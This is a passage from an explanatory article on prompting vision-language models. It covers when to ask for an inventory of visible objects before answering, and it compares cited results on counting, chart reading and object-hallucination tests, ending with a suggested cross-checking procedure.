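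Training can also teach a model to decide when to list what it sees. Huang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-VL models to choose between a direct answer, a list of relevant visual information followed by an answer, and full reasoning. The reward favored shorter formats when the answer was right and penalized them more when it was wrong. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, the 4B model scored 85.6% using 59 tokens per answer, compared with 81.3% and 477 tokens for the version that always reasons. But the ordinary model, which mostly answers directly, scored 84.8%, so choosing a format was only slightly more accurate on this test than mostly skipping the reasoning. The paper's tests measured accuracy rather than hallucination.

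### Which questions suit an inventory

A user who can't see the model's confidence can still go by the type of question. The earlier experiments give some guidance for questions about scenes, relations and small details. Questions about absent objects, counts and charts need a closer look because there are alternatives to an inventory.

For questions about objects that may be absent, a short instruction works better than a description. *Magnifier Prompt* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) told models to observe the image carefully and to trust it over their own knowledge. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose from 79.1% to 83.3%. Visual Description Grounded Decoding had barely changed the same model's score. The instruction cut the false-yes rate from about 30% to 13% but raised the miss rate from 12% to 20%. GPT-4o gave three false "yes" answers instead of five without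 missing more objects, and Gemini 1.5 Pro improved on both kinds of error. Each of these two models answered only 100 questions, so their gains could be partly chance.

Listing objects before counting them makes the count wrong if the list leaves something out. In *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven items in an image of nine and then answered seven. Across 14 models, step-by-step prompting lowered counting accuracy by 4.8% on average, although it helped with mathematics, science and questions about several images. In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) asked models to list the objects before counting them in artificial images of 10 to 18 identical shapes. InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy fell from 46.8% to 13.3%, and the three other older models also did much worse. Gemma 4, released in April 2026, scored 22.9% with a list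 and 22.5% without.

Results are more mixed for photographs and newer models. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared direct counts with step-by-step prompting and, for five of their nine models, with a list of coordinates, one per object. The table shows results on 90 photographs of 2 to 10 objects.

| Exact counts (%) | Direct answer | Step by step | Coordinate list |
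|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 88.9 | 88.9 | 87.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.4 | 76.7 | not tested |
| Grok 4.5 | 58.9 | 76.7 | not tested |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.7 | 65.6 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.6 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2 | 64.4 | 53.3 |

Listing objects first did not help Gemini 3.7 Flash, and on photographs of 8 to 80 objects its accuracy fell from 52% to 47% with a list. On images with fewer objects, a list raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy by 15.5 points but lowered the 8B version's by 8.9 points. A user who needs many counts from one model should therefore try both methods on a few dozen images with known answers. Some models could use hidden reasoning even when they answered without a list, so these results compare showing the steps with not showing them.

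For charts, the natural inventory is a table of the data. In *Format Matters* (2025), all 12 models did better with both a chart and its data table than with the chart alone, but the researchers supplied the tables. A model's own table may have the right layout but the wrong numbers. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the correct rows and columns for 97% of 200 charts, but this figure doesn't cover the values in the cells. Neither experiment tested whether a self-made table prevents false claims. The losses on HallusionBench suggest that a general prose description of a chart is a bad substitute for a table.

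| Kind of question | Suggested approach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | Ask for an inventory | Free descriptions raised accuracy by 4.7 points on GD-Probe, in four small models. No one has run this test with structured lists. |
| Relation | List the two objects and how they relate, but expect little | The text-only version of ChainMPQ gained 3.1 points with LLaVA-1.5, barely more than step-by-step prompting. |
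| Small detail | Answer directly | General free descriptions lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on GD-Probe. Evidence on question-conditioned inventories is lacking. |
| Possibly absent object | Answer directly, with an instruction to trust the image | Fu and colleagues found fewer false "yes" answers, but often more misses. |
| Count | Answer directly with a strong model, and otherwise test both methods | Coordinate lists changed accuracy by −9 to +16 points in Jia and colleagues' test on small counts. |
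| Chart or document | Try a data table for a chart, and answer directly when reading text | Supplied tables helped with charts. Evidence that self-made tables reduce hallucination is lacking. |

### A procedure without access to probabilities

The following procedure uses only prompts to imitate the two selective methods. Experiments support parts of it, but no one has tested it as a whole.

1. Ask the question directly, and tell the model to rely on the image. This instruction is tested, mainly on older models and yes/no questions.
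2. Stop there if the question is about a small detail, the presence of one object or printed text. This rule is inferred from average results for each kind of question.
3. For a suitable question, open a new conversation and ask for a question-conditioned inventory followed by an answer. Tests of this step mostly measured accuracy. Using a new conversation is an inference from how readily models repeat false text that is already in front of them.
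4. Compare the two answers and accept them if they agree. GEASS also uses agreement, but together with probabilities, so relying on agreement alone is inferred.
5. If they differ, look at the part of the image that the disagreement is about. Xie and colleagues tested having a model describe a marked region again, but not as a response to conflicting answers.

In the desk example, the direct answer might be that the cup beside the laptop is not empty, while the inventory lists it as "blue, on its side, empty". The user can settle this by looking. If a program has to do it, the follow-up question should go into another new conversation and leave out both the earlier answers and the disputed claim:

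```
Look at the area right beside the laptop.
Describe what is there and what condition it is in.
```

Simply telling the model to check its work may have no effect or reduce accuracy. Jia and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mark each object on the image, then asked it whether every mark was correct and whether any object was unmarked. Removing that request raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 45.5%. With the request, the model more often gave a higher count than it had marked, and those answers were right only 17% of the time. It seems to have made a new estimate instead of inspecting the image again. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) gives an example of a model that re-examined the image but still failed to correct its initial mistake. A narrow question about one region at least makes it harder for the model to answer with a new guess about the whole image.

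If neither the user nor a second look can settle which answer is right, the better choice depends on the type of question. For small details in GD-Probe, the break rates and estimated fixes imply that when the description changed whether an answer was right, the direct answer was the correct one about three times in four. On scene questions, fixes outnumbered breaks, so the answer with the description was more often right. These figures come from free descriptions by small models, and a question-conditioned inventory might give different results.

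A user can also estimate the model's confidence by asking the direct question several times in separate conversations, if the system allows its answers to vary. A model that gives its preferred answer to a yes/no question 64% of the time would give the same answer five times in a row only about one time in nine. Five identical answers are therefore a reason to keep the direct answer, much as the GEASS gate would. This advice is another inference, and the method requires five calls. It also works less well for reasoning models, which may make the same mistake each time.

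Agreement between the direct answer and the inventory is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model produced both. The checking prompt that Huang and colleagues tested changed only about a third of LLaVA's wrong answers on adversarial questions, and descriptions corrected an even smaller share of errors about small details in GD-Probe. Most errors would therefore pass the comparison in step 4. Adding a "can't tell" option may not catch them either. Jin and colleagues hid essential parts of images and found that reasoning models expressed more doubt but seldom declined to answer. When a false answer would have serious consequences, a person or a separate detector should check the image even if the two answers agree.
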